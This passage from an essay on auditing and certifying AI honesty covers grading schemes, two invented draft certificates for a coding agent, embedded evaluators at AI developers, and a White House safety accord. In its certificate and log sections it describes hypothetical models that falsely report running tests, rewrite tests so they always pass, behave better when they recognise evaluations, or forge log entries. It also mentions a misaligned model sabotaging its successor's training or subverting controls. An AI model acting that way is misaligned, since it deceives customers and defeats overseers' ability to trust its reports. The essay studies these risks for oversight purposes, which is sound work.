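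AI developers have no comparable record, so someone has to estimate the confidence. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, compare their reasons and revise. Barrett and colleagues tried it with language models in place of the experts, which lets outsiders repeat the exercise. But repeatable estimates can be wrong, and a panel of models judging the safety of another model may share its blind spots. Barrett and colleagues also advise having outsiders search for flaws in the argument, which seems more useful for a certificate. An assessor can publish the objections and say which ones the developer answered, without scoring them.

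A third approach rates the quality of the work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give an AI system one of four grades:

1. The assessors did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. It falls short of the industry's baseline.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because it gives assessors something to publish when a company refuses them information. The overall grade is based on a table that rates process and outcome separately at every stage, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it in use.

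The researchers tried the scheme on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Interviews with 11 people exposed problems. For example, the firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and the tool never went into use. But the researchers did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the scheme rates outcomes. One of six outside experts thought the scheme less suitable for general-purpose AI. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from a market for such assessments, helped to fund the research.

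The top grade would also be little evidence that a model is honest, because it compares the developer with the rest of its industry. A developer could earn it by following best practice even if no developer can show that its model is honest.

### Two draft certificates

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software, and customers rely on what the agent says about its own work. The table shows draft certificates for two claims, in the style of a Security Target. All the details are invented.

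| | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | When the model reports that it ran a test, it did | The model does not deceive its operators |
| Scope | One version of the model with fixed instructions and tools, on software tasks of up to four hours | The same configuration and tasks, but every statement or omission that could mislead the customer |
| Assumptions | The log records every test; the model cannot alter the log; the developer hands over the whole log | Neutral questions reveal what the model believes; it behaves the same when it recognises a test; the test situations resemble real ones |
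| Evidence | 30,000 reports from customers' real tasks, each compared with the log | Tests that put the model under pressure to lie, replays of real conversations, and a four-month search by experts with access to the weights and training data |
| Expires | After six months, or on any change to the weights, instructions, tools or logging | The same, or on any confirmed deception or sign that the model had recognised the tests |
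| Audit level | AAL-2 | AAL-2 |
| Strongest wording if the assessors find no failures | "In this configuration, fewer than one in 10,000 reports of a test are false, with 95 percent confidence." | "Experts searched for four months and found no deception in the situations listed. They cannot say how often it occurs in others." |

### Why logs can support the narrow claim

The narrow claim avoids the hardest part of assessing honesty, which is finding out what the model believed. If the model writes "all tests pass" after running only half of them, the report is false and counts against the model, whether it was a lie or a mistake. To check a report, a program finds each claim that a test ran and searches the log for a run of that test on the version of the code the report covers.

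The figure of one in 10,000 comes from the 3/p rule, which requires independent trials, so the assessors should take only one report from each task. If they found three false reports among the 30,000, they could still certify a rate below about one in 3,900. If they found none, but the program recognised only four in five false reports, the limit would be one in 8,000. The assessors could measure the program's detection rate by planting known false reports among those it checks.

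Evaluation awareness is also much less of a problem, because the assessors take their sample from ordinary records afterwards. Customers would have to agree to the sampling, and the sample would have to include the kinds of task that future buyers will set.

The certificate depends on the log being accurate. If the log misses a test that was run, a true report will look false, and someone will investigate. But if the model can write to the log, a false report can pass unnoticed. The assessors should therefore attack the logging system, for example by instructing a copy of the model to forge an entry.

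A dishonest developer could delete awkward records before handing over the log. AAL-1 auditors would largely take the company's word that the log is complete. AAL-2 auditors would confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using, and might catch careless editing, but could miss a sophisticated fraud. The certificate therefore needs to state the audit level as well as the error rate.

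A model with a perfect score could still rewrite a test so that it always passes, run it, and truthfully report that it ran. A customer who took the certificate to mean "this model is honest about its testing" would therefore be wrong, and the developer's advertising might well encourage that mistake.

### Why the broad claim needs weaker wording

The strongest wording a certificate could use for the broad claim describes how the assessors searched and what they found. It gives no failure rate for real use, because the assessors cannot confirm the assumptions behind one. Larger samples would not help, because if the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, 30 million clean results could be as misleading as 30,000.

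If assessors found that a current model lied as often as the older models tested with MASK, the certificate would have to report how often it lied and in what situations. That could be more useful to a customer than a certificate reporting that assessors found no lying, because it would show when to double-check the model's output.

A developer could also try to support the broad claim by combining narrow ones. It can use logs to confirm which files the model changed, which web pages it opened, which messages it sent and whether it stopped when told to. Suppose the developer certifies 20 such claims, each with 95 percent confidence. Barrett and colleagues use a cautious method that adds up the doubt in each claim. Twenty doubts of 5 percent add up to 100 percent, so the method gives no guaranteed confidence that all 20 claims are true.

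For 95 percent confidence in the whole set, each claim needs 99.75 percent confidence. Barrett and colleagues expected it to be very hard to achieve such high confidence in the parts of a safety case, especially where people must judge uncertain future events. Log checks are an exception. Because ln 0.0025 is about −6, the rule for each claim changes from 3/p to 6/p, so the assessors need 60,000 reports per claim instead of 30,000. That makes 1.2 million comparisons, which a computer can do. The larger sample does not increase confidence in the assumptions that the claims share, such as the completeness of the log.

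Together, the 20 claims would cover only what the model says about actions that leave a record. A model can also mislead its operators about its reasons or its opinion of a plan, or by not mentioning a risk it has noticed, and logs can't establish whether it has done so.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for signs of scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators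 to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It provides such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument fits the practice under DO-178C, where reviewers also start long before the software is finished.

Anthropic was the first of the two largest American developers to promise this kind of access. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

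OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to Anthropic's pledge in September by promising the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Two of the projects would produce evidence for a certificate like the broad one above. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens while staff are using the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a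 six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The first project is about as long as an AAL-2 audit and the second about as long as an AAL-1 audit, although both look at only part of the company.

Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which matters almost as much as the right to publish findings. Readers of a Common Criteria certificate can look up what the laboratory left out. Readers of an AI assessment need a similar statement of its limits to tell whether the assessors found no problem in an area or never had access to it.

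Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment and hoped they would lead to it.

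OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. An AAL-2 auditor would want to read the full safety cases and check their evidence.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have four layers of protection. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment and prevent it from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or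 evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after meeting the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

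The order is awkward because companies may hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement, which calls these "minimum internal standards". Unless the companies agree on common standards, auditors could pass developers for meeting different requirements. A Common Criteria vendor can also write a weak Security Target, but it has to use a shared vocabulary and publish the document.

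The accord's commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In August, the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not tell what passing the tests would mean.

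Brundage and colleagues designed their audits around misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They note that these categories largely match the risks covered by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so the same audit could also provide evidence that a company complies with both laws.

### Who would check the auditors?

The accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but the examples in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) are convincing anyway. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might take as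 approval of the whole system. The second example is close to what happened with Ivanti's VPN.

Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed. Desai also describes an existing product that is somewhat like a certificate for AI agents. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC have combined a standard examination of a firm's security controls with technical tests of its agents, and assessors repeat the tests every quarter. Quarterly tests suit products that change often, though a developer may update an agent several times between them.

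Brundage and colleagues want stronger safeguards, under which auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and jobs at AI companies. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, which would remove the incentive that critics blame for lenient Common Criteria laboratories. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. BSI and NIAP have a similar role in Common Criteria, but the accord has no equivalent.

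These proposals also come partly from people with a stake in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments, and from AIUC. This overlap is hard to avoid because few people outside such organisations know enough to design an audit, but it is a reason for the oversight body to answer to somebody else.

Sceptics worry that audits will give false comfort. Kim and colleagues warn that companies may use assessments for "performative compliance", carrying them out only to look responsible. Brundage and colleagues list the danger of a "checkbox exercise" among the main challenges for their own proposal. Kim and colleagues suggest publishing assessment reports regularly, so that a company risks its reputation if it ignores the findings. The certificate's wording also matters, because a sales department could easily shorten an accurate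 statement such as "Experts searched for four months and found no deception" to "certified honest".

Companies may also decline to take part. Kim and colleagues interviewed a lawyer at a large car company who could not imagine any previous employer submitting to an outside assessment, because internal teams know the business better. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, much as US purchasing rules created demand for Common Criteria.
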